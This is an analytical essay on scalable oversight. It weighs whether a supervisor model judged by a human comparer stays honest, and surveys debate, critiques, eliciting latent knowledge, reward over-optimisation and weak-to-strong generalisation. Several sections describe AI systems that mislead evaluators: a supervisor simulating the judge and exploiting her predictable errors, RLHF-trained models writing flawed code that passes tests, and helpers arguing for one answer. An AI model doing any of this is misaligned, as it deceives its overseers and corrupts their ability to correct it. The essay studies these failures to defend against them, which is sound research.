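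Uesato and colleagues compared their agents with others that asked for approval of the action they had taken, to test whether asking about a separate action matters or whether training on immediate approval is enough. They also tried using a trained tampering detector to penalise an ordinary agent. Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval is similar to their own method but depends on stronger assumptions. Decoupled approval also requires foresight from the judge, since she is usually rating an action that wasn't taken. If she couldn't assess a proposal unaided, she would have to rely on the supervisor's forecast, with no result to check it against.

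## Can the judge use the supervisor's help in judging it?

When the judge uses the supervisor's help to compare two of its own answers, she is asking it about its own work rather than the acting model's. This happens in every comparison in Christiano's design, because she questions the supervisor about answer A before she compares A with A′.

Suppose A gives a 95% chance that the shielding will hold and A′ gives 60%. The judge asks the supervisor where the 95% comes from and reads its calculation. She asks whether the calculation allows for wear in the lead, gets a yes, and picks A. The supervisor's weights influenced her choice twice, by producing A and by producing the explanations that persuaded her.

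### How bad help can lower the loss

Let *h* be the supervisor's help, meaning everything it tells the judge about the two answers to a question *q*. As in Christiano's essay on comparisons, her verdict C is 1 for A and −1 for A′, and developers hold A′ fixed. The loss is the average of −C, and the average verdict changes with the weights θ like this:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\big[C\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A\,|\,q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[C\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(h\,|\,q,A,A')\big]$$

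The term with A makes winning answers more likely. The term with *h* makes the help that came before A's win more likely, whether or not that help was true.

Suppose A contains a mistake and A′ is correct. The judge picks A 20% of the time if the supervisor points out the mistake and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The loss is then 0.6 with the warning and −0.2 without it. If the supervisor gives the warning with probability *v*, the expected loss is 0.8*v* − 0.2, so training pushes *v* towards zero. This can lower the loss by up to 0.8 without improving the answers. When the mistake is in A′ instead, the same training rewards the supervisor for pointing it out. The supervisor therefore learns to argue for A, and the judge may not notice, because everything it tells her could be true.

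This depends on the supervisor being able to tell which answer the training will credit. If both answers come from the current model and developers credit one of them at random after the verdict, the same help earns 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the effects cancel. Christiano's judge reveals which answer will be credited by asking about A. The supervisor might also recognise an answer from a rival model or an older version by its style. Crediting at random stops training from rewarding bad help, but doesn't make it reward good help.

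### Separating the help from the verdict

The simplest remedy is to drop the term with *h*, so that training credits the verdict only to the words of the answer. Developers who store the verdicts and fit a reward model to them do this automatically, because the reward model scores the answers without the help as input. But training still favours answers whose mistakes the help fails to reveal. If the supervisor has never learned that lead wears, it will leave wear out of both its calculation and its explanation, so training will keep this mistake while removing those the supervisor can explain.

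The judge could also get help from a frozen earlier version of the supervisor. Training can't change that version, so the loss can fall only if the answers change. But the current supervisor then trains for thousands of steps against the same helper. If the helper catches nearly all arithmetic slips but never notices a wrong figure for the beam's energy, arithmetic slips will become rare and wrong energy figures won't. Developers can replace the frozen copy from time to time, but each copy still lacks whatever the current supervisor has learned since the copy was made, which is the gap that Alfour worried about.

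Developers could also reward the help separately. On questions with known answers, the obvious reward is the improvement in the judge's forecast. Suppose she thinks A has a 50% chance of being the better answer, and the help moves her to 80%. If A is better, her Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.04, so the reward is 0.21. If A′ is better, her score worsens to 0.64, so the reward is −0.39. A helper that gives A a probability of *p* maximizes its expected reward by moving her to *p*. Without a known answer, someone has to judge the help, so rewarding it separately is progress only if help is easier to judge than the answer it concerns.

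### The challenge protocol

Christiano's early essay *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, sets out a scheme in which one learner earns its reward by objecting to another. It uses two independent learning algorithms, also called A and B; here they will be the proposer and the challenger. Each time the system needs to act, it goes through these steps:

1. The proposer suggests an action. With 99% probability the system simply takes it.
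2. In the remaining 1% of cases, the challenger decides whether to object. If it doesn't, the system takes the action and the challenger gets 0.
3. If it objects, a human operator reviews the suggestion, with help from as many further assistants as she wants.
4. She gives the proposer 1 if the suggestion seems good and −1 if it doesn't. She separately gives the challenger 1 if objecting was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
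5. The system drops the suggestion and asks the proposer for another.

The further assistants work the same way, except that the challenger can object to everything they produce, not just 1% of it. For a supervisor, the suggestion would be an answer about the shielding, and the operator would be the judge.

Because the two learners get separate scores, the challenger gains nothing when a bad suggestion succeeds. If it assigns its objection a probability *p* of being upheld, objecting earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it should object only when *p* is above a half. An answer with a 30% chance of a fatal flaw would go through unopposed. A developer could fix this by reducing the penalty for unjustified objections. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, the challenger should object whenever *p* is above about 9%.

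The proposer gets a score only when someone reviews its suggestion, which happens in 1% of cases. If it can't tell which suggestions will be reviewed, it learns to act as though all of them will be. But the system still carries out at least 99% of the bad suggestions, so although the protocol trains the proposer, it offers very little protection against a single disastrous action.

The amount of work the further assistants add depends on how often their own answers need reviewing. Suppose each review uses 20 answers from assistants. If the challenger objects to 2% of those answers, each review causes about 0.4 more on average, for a total of about 1.7 reviews. If it objects to 5% or more, each review causes at least one more on average, and the expected total is infinite. So this kind of help is practical for the operator only if her assistants are already mostly reliable.

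Christiano's scheme depended on three hopes. One was explicability, meaning that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them, and rigorously enough for someone to use the explanations to tell good choices from bad ones. He admitted this was "a tall order". Training a drone on how well it flies, for example, seems far easier than training it to explain each movement of its motors.

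Efficacy means that an operator with assistants can evaluate a suggestion as if she were as smart as they are. She must do this without outside feedback, because everything the assistants learn comes from her choices.

Soundness means that the proposer can't learn to get good scores by undermining the evaluation. The operator can discover weaknesses by running the procedure and then correct them, but only if she can recover from a few failures. She can recover from a false argument, because the challenger can rebut it, but not from an attack that makes the software register approval before anyone consults the challenger.

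An earlier version of the proposal had a "watchdog", a slightly less capable model that filtered whatever the operator was about to read. Christiano removed it because the more capable learners might implicitly communicate with the filter, so its limitations guaranteed nothing. A frozen copy of the supervisor is in much the same position, because it is a bit less capable than the current version, which writes everything the copy reads.

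### Written critiques

When the judge compares answers without a critique, she has to find any flaws herself. A critique gives her a specific claim to check, such as "the calculation ignores wear in the lead".

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a single OpenAI language model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They point out that joint training gives the critic access to any mistake the summariser "knows about". Christiano put both of his models on one network for the same reason. People then listed the flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Human writers had deliberately planted a flaw in some of the summaries. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The help doesn't seem to have made them gullible,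 since the writers considered 71% of the flaws people listed with help to be valid, against 73% of those listed without it.

A supervisor's judge has the different task of choosing between two answers. Saunders and colleagues started with that task. They took the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the truth and checked whether critiques brought one person closer to it. Critiques written by people helped significantly. Those written by the model produced small improvements that could have been noise, and the team abandoned the set-up because it needed too much labelling. The test was somewhat unfair to the critiques, because revealing a flaw that all five people missed would have counted as a mistake.

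Another of their results suggests that help is no easier to judge than answers. People agreed about which of two critiques was more helpful around 75% of the time, and they agreed about which of two summaries was better equally often. But summaries of short texts are easy to judge, and the two rates might differ more for a calculation about shielding.

The model also did not describe all the flaws it could detect. The researchers compared two ways of choosing between two summaries. They kept either the one the model rated better when estimating whether each contained flaws, or the one whose critique a person found less serious. Using the model's estimates led to better choices of summary, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. In some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, using the critiques worked better, partly because an error-free checker confirmed them.

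In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a critic for computer code, rewarding it for helpful comments. For the training, people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI by then, described the results in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The critic missed far fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but it had trained on bugs of the same kind. In the more important test, people judged whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

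So there is good evidence that critics help people find flaws, but much weaker evidence that they help people reach the right verdict.

### Debate between the two answers

A critique may itself be wrong, and nobody has a reason to tell the judge so. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model argues for A and another for A′. Each earns a reward if its answer wins, and each can attack what the other tells the judge. Like the minimax view of comparisons, debate treats the two sides as players in a zero-sum game. The hope is that telling the truth convincingly is the best strategy for both.

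Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Consultancy closely resembles what Christiano described in 2022. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. Software marked which of the debaters' and consultants' quotations really came from the story. Each consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

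| | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Human judges were also better calibrated after debates. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of cases, and in those cases they were right 94% of the time.

Two further findings bear on Christiano's loop. In some debates the human judge could ask questions after each round, but perhaps surprisingly, this made no difference to accuracy. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by sampling many arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted would best persuade the judge. As persuasiveness increased, judges of debates became more accurate, but judges of consultancies became less accurate, because persuasion helped the consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong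 answer. One would expect roughly the same effect as in consultancies if training credited the supervisor's help for the verdict. The researchers only selected arguments and didn't train the models to produce them, so prolonged training might have larger effects.

These results probably overstate how well debate would work for a supervisor. The judges lacked only information, and the quotation software gave them some of it in a form they could trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Two debaters arguing about the accelerator could quote only past measurements.

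Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but the results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering the question alone. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5, didn't significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Longer debates made no significant difference.

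Kenton and colleagues recount that debate did not improve judges' accuracy in two early experiments with human debaters. A 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters were strong humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Judges in that study often made mistakes in consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### When the supervisor picks its own side

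Assigning a consultant the wrong answer half the time is artificial, because a supervisor gives the answer its training has made most likely, which is usually right. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. In debates where one side had chosen its answer, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, but they rejected right ones a little more often.

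Judge accuracy alone can hide this difference. Suppose a supervisor is right 84% of the time. A judge who only questions it accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and is correct 77% of the time. A judge who also hears an opponent accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and is correct 75% of the time. The first judge is slightly more accurate, but she gives right and wrong answers the same average reward, so training on her verdicts can't teach the supervisor which answers are right. With the opponent, right answers get an average of 0.3 more reward than wrong ones.

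Recent evidence from people supports this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure to begin with, the models were just as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. They were relatively less persuasive for falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth. Confidence offers limited protection, because people gave just 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A judge who needs to ask about the shielding is presumably unsure to begin with.

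### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater might support a false conclusion about the shielding with a 100-step calculation in which one step is wrong. Its opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. If the judge expects the opponent to name the step, the dishonest debater wins.

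In prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The prover then picks a small claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim the judge can check. The estimator never has to find the faulty step. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, and if mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole calculation has only a 37% chance of being right.

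The guarantee has conditions, as the summary in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also indicates. The main one is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the small claims must not change the answer to the main question much. The 100-step calculation is far from stable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 99%, the chance that the whole calculation is right rises from 37% to 90%, and no judge could tell 99% from 99.9% by looking at one step. A supervisor would have to support its answers with arguments that depend less heavily on every step. The guarantee is also a mathematical result about how the best strategies perform, so it doesn't establish how accurate human judges would be in such debates.

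### Recursive reward modelling

Critiques and debates help with one comparison at a time. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed building up help in stages. The user trains an agent with a reward model fitted to her judgements, then uses that agent to help her judge the next one, which does a harder task. For the accelerator, she might first train an assistant to check energy figures, which she can verify herself. With its help, she could train a second assistant to check whole shielding calculations, and the second could help her judge the supervisor.

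Each assistant gets its reward for its own task before the supervisor's answers exist, so it can't gain by helping one of those answers win. The scheme also requires that evaluating work be easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note an exception. A yes-or-no question has only two possible outputs, so judging whether "yes" is right is as hard as answering the question. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. Similarly, a supervisor's bare "30%" gives the judge nothing to evaluate until she asks for the reasoning behind it.

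Saunders and colleagues add that the smaller tasks are not always simpler. Judging a plan to deal with climate change may require answers to economic questions, which may themselves require predictions about the climate. They regarded their experiment as a first step towards recursive reward modelling, but they didn't train the summariser on the assisted judgements. That would have tested whether training on better-informed judgements produces a better model, which a supervisor's developers need to know.

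### Networks that grade their own answers

A developer could replace the human judge by having the model grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had one model write several answers to each prompt and score them according to written instructions. They then trained it on the resulting preferences by direct preference optimisation and repeated the process. Over three rounds, both its answers and its grading improved in their tests. *AudioRSI* and *Stepwise Think-Critique* add a reward for correct answers, which limits how far the grading can drift.

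A supervisor that grades its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. Suppose 20% of its answers are wrong and the grader passes every right answer. If the grader misses 20% of the wrong ones, about 5% of the answers it passes will be wrong. If it misses 70%, because the same misconception produced both the mistake and the grade, self-grading lowers the error rate only from 20% to about 15%, even though the grader still passes every right answer.

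There is some evidence that using a judge closely related to the model it judges causes problems. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest. Other work had found that models favour their own output, and the researchers speculate that they also favour output from their own family. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly, on text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information.

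Saunders and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. Saunders and colleagues had trained the models only on human examples, and didn't know whether criticism would still improve faster if they trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning.

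Leike's talk describes an experiment that does train both by reinforcement learning, but keeps them separate. An "honest prover" is rewarded for solving a school mathematics problem correctly and convincing a small verifier that the solution is right. A "sneaky prover" is rewarded for convincing the same verifier that a wrong solution is right. The verifier learns from the known answers to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people judged the honest prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people's accuracy fell. However, the honest prover solved noticeably fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

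A supervisor's developers could copy this only where they know the right answers. Leike also suggested a cheaper check that works without them. Someone inserts a flaw into any answer, and the developers see whether the judge prefers the original. Even if nobody knows how good the original was, the altered version is almost certainly worse. Developers could run this test with the judge working alone, with the supervisor's help, and with help from a model rewarded for hiding the flaw. If the judge does no better with the supervisor than alone, its help isn't improving her comparisons, however useful she finds it. The results will depend on the flaws, though, and Leike warned that it is hard to insert flaws that resemble models' natural mistakes.

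## Will the supervisor say what the acting model knows, or what the judge will accept?

However good her help is, the judge will sometimes pick the worse of two answers, and the supervisor learns from those choices too. Christiano's aim was that its answers should still be at least as correct as the acting model's implicit beliefs, and his one-sentence argument for this in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* contains several steps:

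1. The acting model and the supervisor share a network, so any information the acting model uses about the shielding is already in it.
2. Gradient descent could therefore find a supervisor that reports this information.
3. Gradient descent moves towards a lower loss.
4. So if training produces a supervisor that reports something else, that supervisor must have a lower loss.

These steps leave open whether some other supervisor has a lower loss than the honest one, which depends on the judge.

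### Fifty mistakes in a thousand

Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs of answers about the accelerator, each with one true answer and one false one, and prefers the false answer in 50 of them. If the acting model's information is always correct, a supervisor that reports it wins 950 comparisons. A human simulator, which gives whatever answer the judge will accept, wins all 1,000. If each lost comparison adds 1 to the loss, the average loss is 0.05 for the honest supervisor and 0 for the simulator.

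The two supervisors give the same answers to 950 of the questions, so those comparisons can't distinguish between them, and the 50 mistaken comparisons all favour the simulator. Collecting more comparisons from the same judge doesn't help, because 100,000 of them would contain about 5,000 such mistakes.

This assumes that the supervisor can predict the mistakes. If the judge presses the wrong button at random 5% of the time, a false answer loses 95% of its comparisons, and the honest supervisor has the lowest possible loss.

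Real judges probably make both random and systematic mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions involve long calculations and the judge picks the false answer to 30 of them, while her other 20 mistakes are random. A simulator that gives false answers only to the 40 long questions loses 10 of those comparisons and 20 of the others. That is 30 losses, against 50 for the honest supervisor. The judge's overall error rate is still 5%, but she is usually wrong about one recognisable type of question, so lying about that type wins more comparisons than honesty. Developers should therefore measure her accuracy separately for each type of question and look for any type on which it falls below half.

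Training also can't reinforce a false answer until that answer appears in a comparison. If the compared answers are the supervisor's own samples, an honest supervisor might write a particular persuasive falsehood only once in 10,000 answers. This could delay the problem for a long time, but each time the judge picks the falsehood, training makes it more common.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied the same difficulty for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a year before the discussion with Alfour. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks perfect. But to predict that the camera will keep showing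 a diamond after a theft, the model must in some form have worked out that someone tampered with the camera. A model's latent knowledge is information like this, which it uses but doesn't output. An acting model would have latent knowledge if it predicted that the accelerator would run without setting off the alarm because it had set the alarm's threshold too high.

In their basic proposal, developers add a "reporter", a second head that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases. Two very different reporters could do equally well in that training:

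- A direct translator puts the model's own information into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and says where they are.
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

If the training labels are all correct, a supervisor that reports what the acting model knows has the same loss as one that simulates the judge, and the data don't determine which one gradient descent will find. If people make mistakes, the simulator copies them and gets a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, so training on a judge with 50 predictable errors is harder than the problem most of their report tries to solve.

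They count a method as successful if the model never gives an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer, A′. This is very close to the standard Christiano set for the supervisor in 2022. They don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that the model predicts well because some feature of its calculation reliably tracks the fact in question. Another is that the model understands how people use the relevant words.

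The method only has to work for concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The report says that questions about how good an action's consequences are fall far outside this scope. It suggests that people could instead use answers to concrete questions to decide which future version of themselves to trust with that judgement. This is another reason for a supervisor to answer questions about consequences and leave rewards to the judge.

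### Which reporter is simpler?

Training often finds simple solutions more easily than complicated ones, so it matters which of the two reporters is simpler. Christiano and colleagues start from the intuition that the simulator is more complicated, because it needs a complete model of how a person reasons, whereas the translator only needs to know how the model represents a few human concepts. But the translator may need more computation as the model grows. If the model describes the room in terms of atoms or fields, the translator needs a long calculation to work out how many people are present, while the person to be simulated stays the same.

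*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay that grew out of work with Christiano, starts from nearly the opposite intuition. A model that predicts the world well probably already predicts what people say. A simulator can look up what a person would reply to a question, treating the question as a string of characters without needing to understand it. An honest reporter has to match the model's internal language to English. It might learn to do this from the model's information about people, but not easily if the model represents people as collections of neurons. If the model's picture of how people use language includes their biases, the reporter may also copy those.

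The essay's intuition seems more relevant to Christiano's supervisor. The judge rewards the acting model, which gives it an incentive to learn to predict her, and the supervisor shares the acting model's network.

### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC's researchers treated the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a way the model might work that would cause the method to produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker's case only has to be possible, because the researchers wanted a method that succeeds however the model works internally.

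The builder can start by improving the data. A person who plans the tampering knows what really happened, so she can correctly label a video that would fool anyone else. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get these videos wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for all 100 software weaknesses that a person might think of exploiting. It would pass the training and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

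AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a model that can explain its discoveries might take far more computing power than training one that can only make predictions. ARC gives the example of predicting how a protein folds versus explaining why. Another idea, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions. But this picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a thief, and people could then use it to predict the video but not to label what happened in the room.

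Other proposals depend on how the reporter works. The first four in this table are from the 2021 report, and the other three are from a contest ARC held in early 2022.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise computing time | The model has already worked out where the diamond is | In a very large model, translating could take longer than simulating a person |
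| Penalise reading late stages of the model's calculation | The model works out where the diamond is before it works out the final picture | It may be clear that nobody would notice a theft before it is clear whether there is one |
| Penalise reporters that would also work with other models | A translator fits one model, while a simulator needs only the video | The simulator can recognise its own model and give nonsense answers with any other |
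| Check answers for consistency across many situations | A simulator treats each case separately | The simulator can learn what the checks look for |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers contain information about hidden events | The reporter can encode information in answers that nobody can check |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger models | Small changes should preserve honesty | A stronger model may start to predict in a new way that is easier to simulate around than to translate |
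| Learn from increasingly careful judges and extrapolate | Very careful judges should approach the truth | The reporter may simulate a judge only slightly more careful than those in training |

ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The prizes went to proposals that ARC's existing counterexamples didn't defeat, but ARC then found new counterexamples to those proposals.

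The problem with extrapolating from careful judges also affects the plan to predict slow verdicts from quick ones. Labelling each verdict with the time it took doesn't solve this, because the model may learn how verdicts change with time for real people and then behave unpredictably when developers ask for a verdict after a length of time that no real person has spent.

The other is about rewarding answers that help the judge predict what she will see, such as future readings on a radiation meter. A simulator has access to the model's predicted readings, so it can give the judge a false account, in terms she understands, that leads her to expect exactly those readings. ARC notes that such answers could help her predict better than the truth would.

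*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines a cleverer check based on an idea of Christiano's. One version requires the honest answer to agree with the answer the model expects from a person, but only on questions that a person should understand. This requirement is meant to specify the model's picture of people, so that honesty adds little complexity. But the requirement is trivially met for an imagined person with "rocks for brains", who understands no questions. Such a person doesn't fit the training data, but is so simple that the honest model loses the advantage the requirement was supposed to give it. The essay treats this objection as close to fatal.

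These counterexamples show that each method can fail, but not how often it would. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method exists that always works, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. For someone who had to use a powerful model immediately, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They reasoned that a reporter is unlikely to describe a problem that people can't see unless it is drawing on the model's own information. Using more reporters also produces more false alarms. If 20 reporters each independently raised a false alarm on 1% of safe actions, the judge would have to investigate 18% of safe actions.

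### A debate still needs a judge

Debate seems to help because it replaces an open question about the shielding with the question of which of two answers is better. One objection is that debate only moves the problem. If the judge is a model trained on human verdicts, it can either judge honestly or predict what a person would decide, and both will fit the training data. If the judge is a person, the supervisor can simulate a person who has heard both sides, and people were still wrong in 12% of Khan and colleagues' debates.

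ARC takes much the same position on all forms of AI help. It assumes that the simulator imitates people who have as much help as the developers can give them. It concedes that simulating these people might be so slow or complicated that it is no easier than answering honestly, or that these people might always be right, but says that someone would have to show this.

The objection is too strong for ordinary training, because debate can change which supervisor has the lowest loss without eliminating the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, the judge was right about only 10 of the 40 long calculations, so false answers won. If debate raises that to 24, honest answers win on 60% of those calculations. She is still wrong about the other 16, but a supervisor can exploit her mistakes only if it can predict which calculations she will get wrong.

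### Plans that reach years ahead

Alfour also doubted that the supervisor would know enough, since an acting model might learn to plan years ahead while its supervisor could still assess only one-day plans. Christiano replied that both models learn from the same data.

He said a model might come to plan further ahead by reasoning deductively, testing plans against its own predictions, or taking a method that works for a few steps and repeating it for more. All of these would also help a supervisor work out what a plan will do. Alfour expected a less orderly process, in which a model that tries things in the real world eventually collects enough useful habits of thought to invent new ones as it goes, without storing them in its weights. Training would then have much less control over these new habits.

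Christiano's reply explains how the supervisor could learn about long plans, but access to the same data doesn't ensure that its answers will reflect that data. Its answers depend on its loss, which comes from the judge's comparisons, and the judge is most likely to be wrong about effects that are years away. Even if Christiano is right about the supervisor's abilities, its answers about the third year of a plan might still match the judge's expectations rather than the data.

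But if the judge sets the acting model's rewards before she sees any results, the model has less opportunity to learn to make plans that she and the supervisor can't follow. That ability would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training on text or on tasks that reward results.

To help settle this, researchers could train both heads of one network in a simulated world, at first with plans that take effect within a day. They would then train the acting model on plans lasting a simulated year, while the supervisor's comparisons still covered only the first day. Because the world is simulated, they could check the supervisor's forecasts for the whole year.

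If those forecasts improve as the acting model's plans do, this supports Christiano. If only the plans improve, this supports Alfour, unless training on a few comparisons about long plans is enough to bring the forecasts up to the same level. In that case, the information was in the network, but the supervisor hadn't learned to report it. The tests should include plans whose later effects most judges would get wrong, because on other plans an honest supervisor and a human simulator would give the same forecasts.

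Christiano thought people could study failures of this kind in the laboratory before they became dangerous. But he warned that models trained on feedback from real people might behave well at first and fail only once they exceed human abilities. A supervisor that works well with a competent judge today is therefore weak evidence about later supervisors. Testing with a judge who is already less capable than the model is more informative.

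### When the acting model searches for mistakes

A supervisor can be accurate on average and still fail when the acting model searches for plans the supervisor rates highly. Suppose the supervisor is right about 99% of possible plans, but the other 1% are dangerous and it describes them as the best available. An acting model that picks one plan at random will choose a dangerous one 1% of the time. If it draws 100 plans at random and takes the one with the best description, the chance rises to 63%, and with 500 plans it is over 99%.

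Smaller and more evenly spread errors do less harm. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing a plan that scores 2 points above average then gains 1 point of true value on average, and choosing a plan with an even higher score gains more. Errors do serious harm when the largest ones are overestimates of bad plans, as they would be if a plan scored well because it fooled the judge.

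Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for learned reward models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the large model's score well:

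$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first is for picking the best of *n* answers and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models allowed more improvement before the score fell. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* score is highest at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 64, as WebGPT did, would give about 92% of that improvement.

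Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, also over-optimises, sometimes before the model has gone through its training data once. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that training several reward models and using the more pessimistic scores greatly reduced over-optimisation. This resembles ARC's suggestion to heed any reporter that raises an alarm. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups of reward models don't eliminate over-optimisation, because the models often make the same mistakes.

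Developers can keep collecting comparisons as the acting model's plans change, but these help only if the judge evaluates the new plans correctly. A search for highly rated plans will tend to find the ones she misjudges.

### Models that learn to mislead

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained on human preferences in the usual way learns to mislead people when nobody intends it to, which they call unintended sophistry. Earlier experiments had often used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether answers from the model before and after preference training were correct, then compared these judgments with known right answers.

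The two tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. After training, models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the judges designed. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

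As one would expect from the 50 mistakes, the models removed the errors that judges could see and kept those they couldn't. The judges had little time and, unlike Christiano's judge, no supervisor to question, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But they missed errors in answers to ordinary questions, and the accelerator's judge would face harder questions.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It worked on models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead, but not on models that had learned to mislead during ordinary preference training. They conclude that success on models deliberately trained to mislead is a poor test of such methods.

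In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well true statements could be distinguished from false ones, even on questions harder than those used to train it. So a model can keep the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. But the researchers had put the errors there on purpose, and Wen and colleagues warn against generalising from such cases, which weakens this otherwise encouraging result on latent knowledge.

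### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a judge who knows less than the model she trains. At OpenAI, they used small language models as the judges, let them label data with all their mistakes, and trained much stronger models on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

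If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 75%, then training on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. A strong model that perfectly imitated the weak model would also score 60% and recover none of it.

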